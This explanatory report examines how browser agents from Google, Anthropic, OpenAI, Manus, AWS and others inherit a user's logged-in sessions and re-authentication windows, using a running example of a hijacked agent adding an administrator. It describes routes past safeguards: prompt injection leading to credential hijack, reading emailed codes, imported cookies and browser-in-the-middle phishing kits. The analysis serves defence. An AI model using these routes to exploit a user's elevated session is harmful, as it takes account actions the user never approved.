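Microsoft announced on 13 May 2026 that it was retiring the name Copilot Mode and merging the mode's features into Edge. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* quotes support documents in which Microsoft promises that all actions run locally, and it ranks Edge as the most conservative of the local designs. In the enterprise edition, Copilot can't access passwords or payment methods, and it pauses for the user when a task needs them. At 10:07, however, the agent needs neither, because Ana has already authenticated.

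| Product | Permission that can stay in place | What might interrupt the agent at 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Signing in to a site with a saved password | A veto by the critic, or a confirmation before the form |
| Claude in Chrome | All ordinary actions on a site | The rule on permission settings, or the automatic check |
| OpenAI's extension | Use of one host, or of all websites | A confirmation, if the software treats the change as sensitive |
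| Comet, company account | Actions without confirmation | A request for consent, or a read-only setting for the domain |
| Edge, enterprise edition | None described | Nothing in the rule on passwords and payments |

### ChatGPT Atlas and its two modes

OpenAI instead built a whole browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and released it for macOS on 21 October 2025. Its agent could use sites where the user was signed in, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) also describes a logged-out mode. In that mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent did not use existing cookies and was not logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. The user could therefore decide for each task whether to let the agent use their logged-in sessions.

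Logged-out mode would have removed the danger to Ana at 10:07, but it would also have made the agent useless to her, because without her cookie it could neither add an administrator nor see the invoice. If she had approved a login so that it could see the invoice, the agent would have been back in her account, able to do whatever that login allowed. The mode worked best for tasks that needed no account, such as comparing prices.

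Atlas also had a safeguard often called watch mode. On specific sensitive sites, such as banking sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Ana could therefore intervene, but watching didn't count as approving any particular step, and the safeguard might not have covered an ordinary business service.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, after a wind-down of about 30 days, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas is no longer available. OpenAI moved the agent's work to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser and can also use the user's regular Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* presents these as separate plugins, so the user still chooses between separate and shared sign-ins, but now does so by choosing a plugin.

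### When the service asks again at 10:31

At 10:07 the service doesn't prompt for re-authentication, so only the browser or extension can stop the agent. Unless the service has extended the window, it has closed by 10:31, and the next sensitive request triggers a prompt from the service. Whether the agent gets past that prompt depends on what the service accepts as authentication.

The agent may be able to complete a password prompt without Ana. In Chrome, once she has let Gemini sign in to a site through Google Password Manager, the site stays on a list headed "Gemini can sign in for you" until she removes it. Google doesn't specify whether this permission extends to a password prompt inside a session that is already open. If it does, the agent can obtain a new elevation window using a permission Ana gave weeks earlier. The model still never sees the password, but the service records a fresh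 authentication whichever software filled the field. Some other password managers prompt for a fingerprint each time.

If the agent stops and Ana types the password herself at 10:32, the service has evidence of a human act. But this also gives the session elevated access until 11:02, and the agent is about to resume using that session. Edge's rule leads to the same result. Keeping passwords away from Copilot ensures that Ana is at the keyboard for the prompt, but the agent can then use the elevated access for half an hour.

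An emailed code is weaker, because Ana's mailbox is probably open in the same profile. Site-level limits do help here, because the mailbox is on another origin. Chrome's gating function would have to admit it to the task, and OpenAI's extension would ask Ana about the mail host unless she had chosen to always allow it. But a code that the service has just demanded looks highly relevant to the task, so software that judges relevance, or Ana herself, may allow access to the mailbox.

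A passkey that requires a fingerprint works best, because Ana has to be there to touch the sensor. But her fingerprint, like her password, still begins a period of recent authentication that isn't limited to one action.

What the agent can access also depends on what other software Ana has installed. OpenAI's desktop app offers a Computer plugin that operates other applications and, on macOS, requires screen-recording and accessibility permissions. If Ana allows the agent to use her messaging app, it can also read the codes that arrive there.

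### The case for sharing the session

The strongest argument for this design is that credentials stay on the user's device. According to TechSpot, Comet stores passwords and card details in the operating system's secure vault and never on Perplexity's servers. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* explains that someone who hijacks a local agent can use the logins on one device, whereas a breach at a company that stores sessions in the cloud could expose whole account profiles, including those that teams share. That is a good reason to run the browser locally for a user who worries mainly about the provider's security.

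It defends against theft, but the harm at 10:07 comes from what the agent asks the service to do. Nothing is stolen. The cookie stays on Ana's laptop, and her browser sends it to the right service over a secure connection. Some of what is on the page does leave the laptop. Anthropic warns that screenshots add whatever is visible in the agent's tabs to the conversation, and that the company can keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automatic check. The screenshot will include any recovery code or secret key the service displays.

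A second advantage is that local passkeys work as they would without an agent, because Ana's fingerprint sensor and security key are attached to the computer where the page is open. If a service demands its strongest proof of identity at the moment of a sensitive change, Ana can supply it on the spot. This doesn't help when she has recently re-authenticated and the service still accepts sensitive changes without new proof.

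Defenders also point out that the user can watch the agent. In Chrome, the agent works in a visible tab, and the browser shows a log of its steps and a button for taking over. Google calls monitoring the most important protection. But it also allows subscribers to its Ultra plan up to 200 multi-step tasks a day and lets several run at once, and few people will watch that many. Anthropic invites people on its product page to "start a workflow and move on". Even if Ana were watching, she would have to notice the administrator form and press Stop before the agent submitted it. The browsing history could later help her find out what had happened, but the new administrator might already have used the access.

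### Where the four conditions fail

Ana entered her password herself at 10:00 to change a billing address, but this unlocked every guarded change until the window closed. The shared session therefore fails the last three conditions before any browser safeguard applies, and none of the products changes the service's rule.

A browser confirmation can do better, when it appears, because it lets the user decide on a single change. If Chrome stops the agent and asks Ana to take over, she sees the service's own form, with the new administrator's name in it, and decides whether to press the button. A single-action approval in Claude also covers only one step, though its value depends on whether the prompt describes that step accurately. Permission for a whole site covers far more and can be used any number of times.

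It is hard to make the confirmation appear "whatever the agent does", as the definition requires. Chrome can distinguish its agent's click from Ana's, but it has to infer from the page what the click will do. The service can identify the request that creates an administrator, but it receives the same cookie whether Ana or the agent clicked. Chrome could require a human click for every form the agent submits, which would catch the change at 10:07 without having to infer what it does. But this would also interrupt every search box and filter that works as a form, and it would miss services that save a change as soon as someone moves a switch. So vendors use models and lists to decide when to ask, and a sensitive step that these misjudge goes through on Ana's authority without her confirmation.

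## Remote browsers that hand control back for logins

A remote browser keeps its own cookies, so when an agent first opens Ana's company account there, the service shows a login page even if Ana is already logged in on her laptop. The agent doesn't have her password, so it stops. Ana takes control to log in (takeover), then returns control (handback) so the agent can continue in the session she opened.

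### Signing in to ChatGPT's cloud browser

OpenAI's cloud browser belongs to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, and it keeps working after the user shuts the computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's help page as of late November 2026, describes a login in these steps:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page that the product supports, and pauses.
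2. A separate review model checks the request, and where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows a secure form. The user can check the website's address and a preview of the sign-in page, or inspect the live page.
4. The user enters a username and password, and a two-factor code if the website wants one.
5. The form sends these directly to the remote browser, which logs in.
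6. The agent resumes in the signed-in session.

The model never sees the username or password, and OpenAI doesn't store them. A planted note therefore can't make the model reveal the password, and the agent can't re-enter it by itself when the service next requires it.

If the agent gets stuck on something else, it asks the user to take over the whole browser from a phone or computer. The user can also request a takeover link at any time. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a test from the day after launch, found that takeover sometimes failed because the screen froze or the login panel never appeared. Takeover worked better on an iPhone, where the reviewer solved several CAPTCHAs before the agent could continue.

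By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website in the cloud browser. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. As with OpenAI's Chrome extension, permission for a site covers both its invoices and its administrator page.

OpenAI therefore keeps site permission separate from approval of consequential actions. It designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation in the chat before a step that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or account commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Adding an administrator would reasonably count as an account commitment, but OpenAI doesn't list it among its examples.

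A login protects an account much more reliably than a confirmation in the chat, because the service does not show the account without a valid session, whatever the model does. Once the agent is signed in, only OpenAI's software can keep it from the administrator form, as in the shared browser.

### From stopping at logins to staying signed in

The cloud browser originally could not log in to websites. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited it to public pages. The browser did not accept credentials or make payments, and the cookies it could save did not let it sign in anywhere. An agent under those rules could not have added an administrator to Ana's account or fetched her invoice.

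On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Plus and Pro subscribers could sign in to some websites, including with a password manager. The login now persists for future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data in ChatGPT's settings. Because the cookies are stored in the cloud, the login also works on the user's other devices. The MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use them from a Mac.

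Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argued the next day that users should worry about the cookie that remains after login, rather than the password. The cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and it sits on a computer the user can't see. That is correct, and the argument is even stronger for a session the user has just re-authenticated.

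Persistent logins save Ana from entering her password for every invoice, but the service can't distinguish a login she still wants the agent to use from one she forgot about weeks ago.

### Operator, Manus and the developers' versions

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 2025) presented an agent with its own remote browser. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and it did not collect or screenshot what the user typed during takeover. Operator was also supposed to ask for approval before significant actions such as sending an email. It required close user supervision on email and financial sites, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions. By July 2025, OpenAI had merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

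Manus, another general-purpose agent, has a remote browser with the same takeover rule for passwords and payment details. According to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser*, the company encrypts and saves cookies and other login data, with the user's consent, and loads them into later sessions. The user can delete all of this data at once, but Manus warns that sessions already running may remain logged in. Deleting the data may therefore not log out an agent that is misbehaving.

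Manus' user guide *Cloud Browser* covers verification steps such as codes sent by text message. The user receives a notification, takes over, enters the code and hands control back. Manus advises users to complete only the verification and hand control back immediately.

Other companies sell remote browsers to developers, who decide how the handover works. One such browser is AgentCore Browser from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* explains how to disable the automation connection with one command while a person enters credentials that the agent shouldn't see, and re-enable it with another in the same browser session.

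Since 6 February 2026, AWS has also let developers save a login and reuse it. The developer logs in once and saves the cookies to a profile, and later browsers that start from that profile are already signed in. AWS announced the feature in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) for companies that run hundreds or thousands of automated sessions a day.

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* gives the most explicit example of a handback. A script opens GitHub's login page, sends a person a link to the live browser with an instruction to log in, and waits. When the person logs in and selects "Done", the script receives a success result and goes straight to a settings page in the same browser. If the person selects "Failed", the script receives the reason instead. Neither result limits what the script may do next in the account.

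### What the agent holds after handback

When a user takes over a remote browser to log in, the agent doesn't see the password, but it gets the logged-in session once the user hands control back, because the cookie remains in the remote browser. If entering the password also opened an elevation window, the service recorded that against the session, so the window stays open regardless of who controls the browser next.

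Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT to change the company's billing address and then fetch an invoice. She is still logged in on the cloud browser from the day before, and the elevation window $W$ is again 30 minutes. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its secure form also handles a password prompt inside an open session, so this example assumes Ana uses the takeover link.

| Time | What happens | In control | What the service does |
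|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | The agent submits the new billing address | Agent | Asks for Ana's password |
| 10:00 | Ana takes over and enters her password | Ana | Opens the window |
| 10:01 | Ana hands back, and the agent finishes the address change | Agent | Accepts |
| 10:05 | The agent opens the list of invoices | Agent | Shows the page |
| 10:07 | The agent submits the new administrator | Agent | Accepts |
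| 10:31 | The agent sends another sensitive request | Agent | Asks for Ana's password |

At 10:07 the service applies the same rule as it did to Ana's own browser and gets the same result. If Ana authenticates at $t_{\text{auth}}$ and hands back at $t_{\text{h}}$, the agent has elevated access for

$$\max\bigl(0,\; W-(t_{\text{h}}-t_{\text{auth}})\bigr).$$

Here that is 29 minutes. Manus's advice to hand back control immediately makes sense for finishing the task, but it gives the agent nearly the whole window. Ana could keep control until 10:30, but few people would wait half an hour for an agent to download a file.

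The agent may get a window of elevated access even if nobody changes an address. Under the usual rule, $t_{\text{auth}}$ is the time of the last authentication, including logins. Suppose the cloud browser has no saved login, and Ana signs in at 10:05 only so that the agent can fetch the invoice. At 10:07 her authentication is two minutes old, so the service lets the agent add the new administrator. If the agent had been working in her own browser with only her 09:00 login, the service would have asked for her password. A remote browser therefore gives the agent elevated access after every new login, unless the service records re-authentication separately from login.

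Manus also suggests logging in to frequently used accounts before assigning tasks, to avoid interruptions. This helps security too, because if Ana logs in on Monday and gives the agent its task on Tuesday, her session is still valid but the recent-login window has closed.

A provider can't easily end the elevated access on its own. It could delete the site's cookies at handback, but that would log the agent out, and the agent couldn't get the invoice. Restoring a copy of the cookies from before the takeover would often fail too, because the service keeps the authentication time in its own records. If the session identifier hasn't changed, the old cookie leads to the same record, which now shows a recent authentication. The provider would need the service to accept a request that ends the elevated access without logging the agent out.

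OpenAI, Manus, AWS and Cloudflare all describe how control returns to the agent or script, but none of them documents how to remove the extra permission first. No one appears to have published a test of which guarded actions an agent can complete after a takeover. Such a test would be easy to run on an account made for the purpose. The tester would re-authenticate during the takeover, hand control back, and have the agent attempt a different guarded change.

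Saved profiles could also copy an elevated session into several browsers. According to AWS's *Using browser profiles*, multiple browsers can run independently from one profile. If a developer saves Ana's cookies at 10:01 and starts three browsers from them, all three hold the session she has just elevated. Unless the service ties that session to one browser or network address, three agents can make guarded changes until 10:30.

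### Why passkeys don't fit easily

A passkey should be a good way to require Ana's presence, but a remote browser separates the passkey from the page that requests it. Her private key is on her phone or laptop, while the login page is open in a data centre. For AgentCore, AWS's *Live View* describes a server that streams the remote browser to the person's screen and lets them interact with it. When a website in that browser requests a passkey, the browser looks for an authenticator it can reach, but Ana's fingerprint sensor is attached to another machine. Scanning a code with her phone doesn't usually help, because that method uses Bluetooth to check that the phone is near the computer running the browser.

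The provider's web page also can't pass the request to her laptop, because her local browser is showing the provider's site and normally lets a site request signatures only for its own domain. *BitM Up! Session Stealing in Seconds Using the Browser-in-the-Middle Technique* (Brown, Astranova and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's security firm Mandiant, explains that the same restriction defeats attackers who put their own browser between a victim and a real website.

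A remote browser can forward WebAuthn authentication to the user's own device if someone makes an exception in the local browser. AWS supports this in WorkSpaces Secure Browser, which employees, rather than agents, use to browse on a remote machine. AWS's *Using WebAuthn redirection in remote browser sessions* describes how the forwarding works. Its *Amazon WorkSpaces Secure Browser now supports WebAuthn redirection for local Chromium browsers* (December 2025) announced support for security keys, passkeys and built-in fingerprint readers.

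An administrator has to enable redirection in the product and set a policy on each user's local browser, which AWS requires to be at least Chrome 136 or Edge 137. The policy lists trusted origins. Microsoft's *Allowed Origins for Proxied WebAuthn Requests from Remote Desktop Applications* explains that a listed origin may request authentication for domains it could not ordinarily claim. The policy accepts only exact HTTPS origins, with no wildcards.

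This exception suits a company that manages its employees' computers and trusts one remote-browser portal. It is much harder to offer to the public because an agent provider can't set the policy on its customers' laptops, and if browsers gave every website the same power, phishing sites would have it too.

OpenAI, Manus, AWS (for AgentCore) and Cloudflare do not document this kind of forwarding for their agent browsers, so users fall back on other methods. In *What are passkeys for AI agents?*, Giordano, a co-founder of Notte, which sells cloud browsers, considers passkeys and autonomous agents incompatible by design for now. He recommends keeping a password and second factor active on the account, or having a person set up the session once and reusing its cookies. He also mentions remote machines with a virtual security chip that holds a passkey for the agent, but says these are still rare.

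If the account keeps a password as a fallback for the agent, attackers can use that password too, and the accompanying code may arrive somewhere the agent can read. With a saved session, a person has to return whenever the website asks for the passkey again, which Giordano counts as a drawback. For Ana's account it is an advantage, because the service can require her presence before a sensitive change. Assigning a passkey to the agent would remove that advantage, since the agent could satisfy the prompt without her.

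Redirection would not solve the handback problem either, because Ana's touch on her laptop would still open the elevation window in the remote browser.

### A habit that phishers exploit

Long-standing security advice is to check the address bar before typing a password. During takeover, users type their password into a window on one company's site that shows another company's login page. Critics can fairly object that some phishing attacks work the same way.

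In a browser-in-the-middle attack, the victim sees the genuine login page, but it is open in the attacker's browser. Brown and colleagues compare this to sitting down at the attacker's computer and signing in for them. Mandiant's tool for testing such attacks, Delusion, can save the resulting browser profile so that the tester can resume the session without copying cookies by hand. Push Security's *Desktop control & streaming*, which makes a similar comparison, says that legitimate streaming tools make the malicious ones harder to filter out.

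Criminals sell the technique as a service. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February on one such service, Starkiller, which starts a Chrome browser in an isolated container, loads the real login page and forwards everything the victim types. Its customers can watch the victim's session live and steal the cookies. Abnormal AI, a security company, describes a kit called iAuthFlow v2 that can also enrol a new passkey after the victim has signed in to Google through the attacker's browser. The attacker controls that passkey and so keeps access to the account, although the victim signed in for a different purpose.

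OpenAI's response is the review model, plus the address and preview that the user sees before typing anything. These protect Ana well when a planted link leads her agent to a fake login page. On sites where the secure form works, she also doesn't have to type her password into a streamed picture of a page.

But none of these checks runs when the request comes from someone else. A criminal can send Ana an email that reads "Your agent needs you to sign in" with a link to an attacker's browser. If she has answered several genuine requests that week, the message will look familiar. It isn't known whether, or by how much, takeover increases the risk of falling for such a message. Still, providers could reduce the danger by showing sign-in requests only inside their own app, so users have a reason to distrust any that arrive by email.

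### What isolation gains, by the four conditions

Isolating the agent in a remote browser removes much of the danger of sharing a browser with the user. If Ana re-authenticates on her laptop at 10:00 to change the billing address herself, the agent in the cloud does not gain the elevated access. It also cannot use her bank login or her open mailbox. Shapira and colleagues list activation of the user's camera or microphone as a threat only for agents that run as extensions, but their attack on personal information also applies to remote agents that keep logins.

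The protection weakens as logins accumulate. Manus encourages users to sign in to services such as Gmail, Slack, Stripe and GitHub in its cloud browser, so someone who follows that advice gradually ends up with a browser on Manus's computers that is logged in to many of their accounts, much like a browser they share with the agent. For banks and other sensitive sites, Manus recommends the user's own browser instead, because websites often challenge connections from data centres. Users then share their own session with the agent for the accounts where isolation would help most. Websites can also block OpenAI's cloud browser, although OpenAI signs its requests so that websites can recognise them, as *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains.

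Separate cookies also don't limit what the agent can reach through connected apps. ChatGPT can use these apps together with the cloud browser, and in one of OpenAI's examples it tracks a package using details from the user's email. If Ana has connected her mailbox and the service sends its codes there, the agent may be able to read a code even though the cloud browser has never opened her mail.

Where the agent has no such route, the first of the four conditions is largely met at the moment of authentication. The model never sees the password, so at 10:31 the agent has to stop and wait for Ana to enter it. This is better than giving the agent standing permission to sign in with a saved password.

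The second condition is harder to meet. The secure form can accurately show Ana where her password is going, but she also needs to know what the agent will be able to do with the session afterwards. Full takeover gives her a better view, because she can read the service's own page and press the final button herself. OpenAI does not specify whether the acting model writes the confirmations shown in the chat.

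The remaining conditions fail at handback for the same reason as in the shared browser. Ana can limit the damage by making sensitive changes in her own browser and leaving the cloud browser with a login whose elevation has already expired. The agent could still fetch the invoice, but the service would require her password to add a new administrator. This depends on Ana getting the timing right and refusing any password prompt she didn't expect.

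OpenAI already asks for narrower approval when an agent makes a payment. On 13 November, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an always-on ChatGPT agent pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent receives a substitute credential for the checkout, never the card details. An administrator change involves no payment and so doesn't trigger this approval, which means Ana's earlier login is enough unless the service itself asks her to approve the change.

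## Separate local browsers, imported cookies and approved password filling

A remote browser protects Ana's own sessions by moving the agent to another company's computers. Giving the agent its own browser on her laptop achieves much the same separation. But people want their existing logins in the new browser, so companies have built ways to copy cookies into it or have a password manager fill in the password. Where the browser runs then no longer determines whose session it holds, and elevation depends on the session.

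### The browsers in Claude Cowork and the ChatGPT app

Claude Cowork is the part of Anthropic's desktop app for longer tasks. In late August 2026 Anthropic added a browser that opens in a side panel beside the task. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, the task runs in the cloud, but the browser is part of the desktop app, which has to stay open and online. Claude can't see the logins in the user's own browser. The user signs in to sites in the panel, and Claude can still use those logins in later sessions on that computer. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, suggests, among other uses, collecting the month's invoices from a vendor portal, which is almost exactly Ana's task.

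The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar browser. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser keeps its own cookies, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. For tasks that need a session already open in Chrome, OpenAI directs the user to its Chrome extension, and ChatGPT may suggest the switch. Switching spares the user from signing in again, but ChatGPT then no longer works in a browser with separate cookies.

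Suppose Ana signed in to the company's account in Cowork's browser on Monday. On Friday at 10:00, she re-enters her password in Chrome to change the billing address. The service now has two sessions for her, each with its own authentication time, and only the Chrome session has elevated access. When the agent tries to add the new administrator in Cowork's browser at 10:07, the service asks for a password the agent doesn't have, because Ana last authenticated that session four days ago. If she had signed in again there at 10:05, the service would have accepted the change, as it would after a fresh login in a remote browser.

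The agent's browser also runs on the same machine as Ana's fingerprint sensor, so passkeys should be easier to support than in a remote browser. Neither company's help page mentions passkeys.

Saved passwords can undo the protection at 10:07. Shapira and colleagues list separate local browsers among the targets of what they call credentials hijack. In one version, a hostile page directs the agent to extract an autofilled password. In another, the agent uses a signed-in session to start a password reset. OpenAI's built-in browser supports autofill and password management. If Ana saves her password there, the service's prompt may appear with the field already filled, so the agent only has to press the button. Shapira and colleagues also consider these agents especially vulnerable to attacks on local files. A file of recovery codes in Ana's Downloads folder could help an agent get past a second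 factor.

A separate browser makes it easy for Ana to limit what the agent can do. She can create a second user on the company's account, with a role that only allows reading invoices, and sign in to the panel there as that user. The agent then can't add an administrator, even just after the password is re-entered, because re-authentication doesn't add permissions to the role.

### Importing cookies into the agent's browser

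To save users from signing in again on every site, Cowork offers to import cookies the first time its browser opens. The user chooses a browser to import from, clears any unwanted sites from a list, and confirms. On macOS and Linux the import works from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox, but on Windows only from Firefox.

Anthropic now selects every site by default for cookie import, including banking, email and single sign-on sites, which the list labels and puts first. The version of the help page last updated on 26 August 2026 said those sites started unchecked, and the launch post describes the same older default. Someone who has read only the launch post and clicks straight through will import cookies that the post describes as left out.

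The labels help anyone who reads the list, but the old default was safer because some of these sites can help an agent get past a re-authentication prompt. An imported mailbox login lets the agent read emailed codes. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft standard against cookie theft, notes that most sign-in providers (companies such as Google whose login other sites accept) don't require a password from a user who is already logged in. So an agent with the provider's cookie may be able to log in to services whose own cookies Ana didn't import. A service may count that login as recent unless it checks the provider's `auth_time`.

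Importing a bank's cookie into the built-in browser makes little sense, because that browser may not open the bank's site. Anthropic blocks banking sites by default in Claude in Chrome and says the built-in browser has the same safeguards.

Anthropic turns cookie import on by default for Team and Enterprise plans, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA, its configuration for US health-privacy rules. An owner can turn it off, but cookies that employees have already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them.

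OpenAI added a way to import cookies and other site data from Chrome to Atlas, its now-discontinued browser, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas release notes*. When OpenAI retired Atlas, it didn't let users move cookies or active sessions to another browser. Its help page for the ChatGPT app's built-in browser doesn't describe any import feature.

### When a copied cookie carries elevation

Let $s$ be the session identifier in Ana's cookie, and suppose the service stores the end of the elevation window, $E(s)$, under that identifier alone. It accepts a sensitive request that carries $s$ at time $t$ if the session is valid and

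$$t \le E(s).$$

This rule doesn't depend on which browser sent the request or when that browser got the cookie. If Ana imports the cookie on Monday and re-authenticates in Chrome on Friday at 10:00, the service sets $E(s)$ to 10:30 for both browsers. At 10:07 the agent adds the administrator from the panel, using the elevated access Ana gained in Chrome. The panel is a separate browser, as Anthropic's launch post says ("Claude's browser, not yours"), but the session imported into it is still Ana's.

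Some services may instead issue a new session identifier after re-authentication and stop accepting the old one, or record the elevation in a second cookie. An import copies the cookies that exist at that moment, so with these services it matters whether the import happens before or after re-authentication. The table shows what happens at 10:07 if Ana re-authenticates in Chrome at 10:00 and nothing else ties the session to her browser.

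| How the service records elevation | Ana imports at 09:50 | Ana imports at 10:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Under a session identifier that stays the same | Accepts the administrator | Accepts the administrator |
| Under a new identifier, issued at 10:00 | Asks for a new login | Accepts the administrator |
| In a second cookie, issued at 10:00 | Asks for her password | Accepts the administrator |

Checking the network address wouldn't help, because both browsers run on the same laptop. Ana usually can't find out which method her service uses, so signing in to the panel directly is safer than importing cookies. She has to log in once, and the agent gets a session with its own authentication time.

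### Device Bound Session Credentials

Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, calls a session cookie a bearer token, because anyone who holds it can use it, however strong the login was. Device Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC, ties the session to a key that stays on one device. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for web developers, describes the steps:

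1. After a login, the server sends its usual cookie and a header inviting the browser to register a key.
2. Chrome generates a key pair. It stores the private key in secure hardware if the device has it, and sends the public key to the server.
3. The server records the public key with the session and replaces the long-lived cookie with one that expires after, for example, ten minutes.
4. When that cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the next request and contacts the server's refresh address, which returns a challenge.
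5. Chrome signs the challenge. The server checks the signature, issues another ten-minute cookie, and Chrome sends the request it had held back.

A thief who copies the cookie can't renew it on another machine. If the server issued the cookie at $t_i$ with a lifetime of $L$, a copy made at $t_c$ works for another $t_i + L - t_c$. Suppose Chrome renews Ana's cookie at 10:00 with a ten-minute lifetime, and someone copies it at 10:03. The copy works for seven minutes, long enough for the change at 10:07, but a copy made on Monday would no longer work on Friday.

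DBSC should also interfere with imports into Cowork's browser. An ordinary copy of the cookies doesn't include access to the key, so the imported login would stop working within minutes. Ana would then have to sign in to the panel herself, which is safer. W3C warns that any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from the key, so the protection is weaker within one machine than between two. Imported logins should rarely fail this way for now, because Cowork can import from Chrome only on macOS and Linux, while Chrome enables DBSC by default only on Windows.

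An agent in Ana's own Chrome is unaffected. Suppose her cookie expires at 10:06. When the agent submits the administrator form at 10:07, Chrome pauses the request, signs the challenge, gets a new cookie and sends the form without asking Ana. W3C decided against building DBSC on WebAuthn partly because WebAuthn keys are meant for use with explicit user intent, whereas DBSC needs keys that the browser can use silently. W3C also says DBSC won't prevent temporary access by an attacker on the user's device. DBSC is meant to force malware to act locally, where it is easier to detect, but a browser agent in Chrome already acts locally, and with the user's permission.

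### Who uses device binding so far

Google began gradually releasing DBSC with Chrome 145 on Windows. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced its public availability on Windows on 9 April and reported a significant fall in session theft for protected sessions, but gave no figure. On 28 May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was generally available and on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. The macOS release, also gradual, began with Chrome 147. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme describes testing DBSC in August on a Mac that Google had put in a control group, with the necessary key service switched off.

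Websites also have to add support, and few outside Google appear to have done so. Helme's company, Report URI, which collects security reports from browsers, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. On 22 September, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device. Its customers are mostly developers and security professionals, so an ordinary site would probably have a lower share. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) describes experimental server support in .NET 11, Microsoft's development platform.

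Browsers without DBSC ignore the server's invitation and keep the ordinary cookie. Even a supporting browser may send a request without the short-lived cookie if, for example, the security chip is busy. Rubery therefore suggests a service can keep a second, long-lived cookie for these cases and require the short-lived one for sensitive operations. The service could then refuse the administrator form when the request uses an old copy of Ana's cookies. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme reports two bugs that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work.

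### How 1Password signs in for Claude

A user can also let an agent log in without copying a cookie or typing a password. The password manager 1Password launched an integration with Claude on 16 July 2026. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) presents it as a way to give the agent access without exposing credentials. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for macOS that requires the Claude in Chrome extension. The login therefore takes place in Ana's own browser.

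According to 1Password's security documentation, the Claude desktop app first pairs with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that the Claude app is genuine, comes from Anthropic and is on 1Password's list of partners. Ana confirms the pairing for her account, and 1Password saves it.

Each agent session then gets its own identity. The Claude app declares an identifier for the session, 1Password issues keys for it, and every later request has to include proof that the sender holds those keys. Another session can't use the logins Ana approves for this one. But 1Password has to trust the Claude app to identify its sessions accurately.

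When the agent reaches a login page, it requests a credential and can attach a short reason. The 1Password app shows Ana the matching login, and she can approve it, choose another or refuse. She confirms with a biometric check. 1Password treats the agent's reason as untrusted and displays it as plain text, so the agent can't use it to imitate 1Password's interface.

After she approves, the desktop app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which fills it only into a page that matches the website saved with it. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code, submits the form and confirms the submission. If this fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. Like OpenAI's secure sign-in form, this process keeps the password away from the model.

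The extension keeps the approved login encrypted in memory. It discards the login when the agent reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. While the agent controls a tab, 1Password removes its usual suggestions from the page so the agent can't click them to reach other logins.

Suppose Ana isn't signed in to the service on Friday morning. At 10:05 the agent reaches the login page for the invoices, Ana touches her fingerprint sensor, and 1Password signs her in. At 10:07 the agent submits the new administrator, and the service accepts because the last authentication is two minutes old. Her fingerprint released a password to 1Password's extension, but the service received only the password and code, as if she had typed them.

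1Password's guarantees cover how it stores, approves, delivers and fills the credential. Its documentation lists what the agent does in a signed-in session among the accepted risks. Once the credential is filled, Ana depends on the safeguards in Anthropic's product.

### Whether a second fill needs a new approval

At 10:36, after the elevation window has closed, the agent attempts another guarded change and the service prompts for Ana's password. If 1Password can fill it in without her involvement, the fingerprint she gave at 10:05 will have opened a second elevation window as well as the first.

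The documentation is unclear on whether it can. 1Password promises that a human approves every release of a credential and that the next request starts with another prompt. Anthropic also describes an approval each time Claude needs a login. Taken alone, these statements suggest that Ana would have to approve again at 10:36.

But her approval releases the login until the agent session ends, and the extension keeps it ready in memory for up to nine hours. There would be little reason to hold it that long if every use required a new release. Anthropic also describes the approval as "per task", and ITPro reported in *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* that Claude can complete multi-step workflows without prompting the user for credentials at each step.

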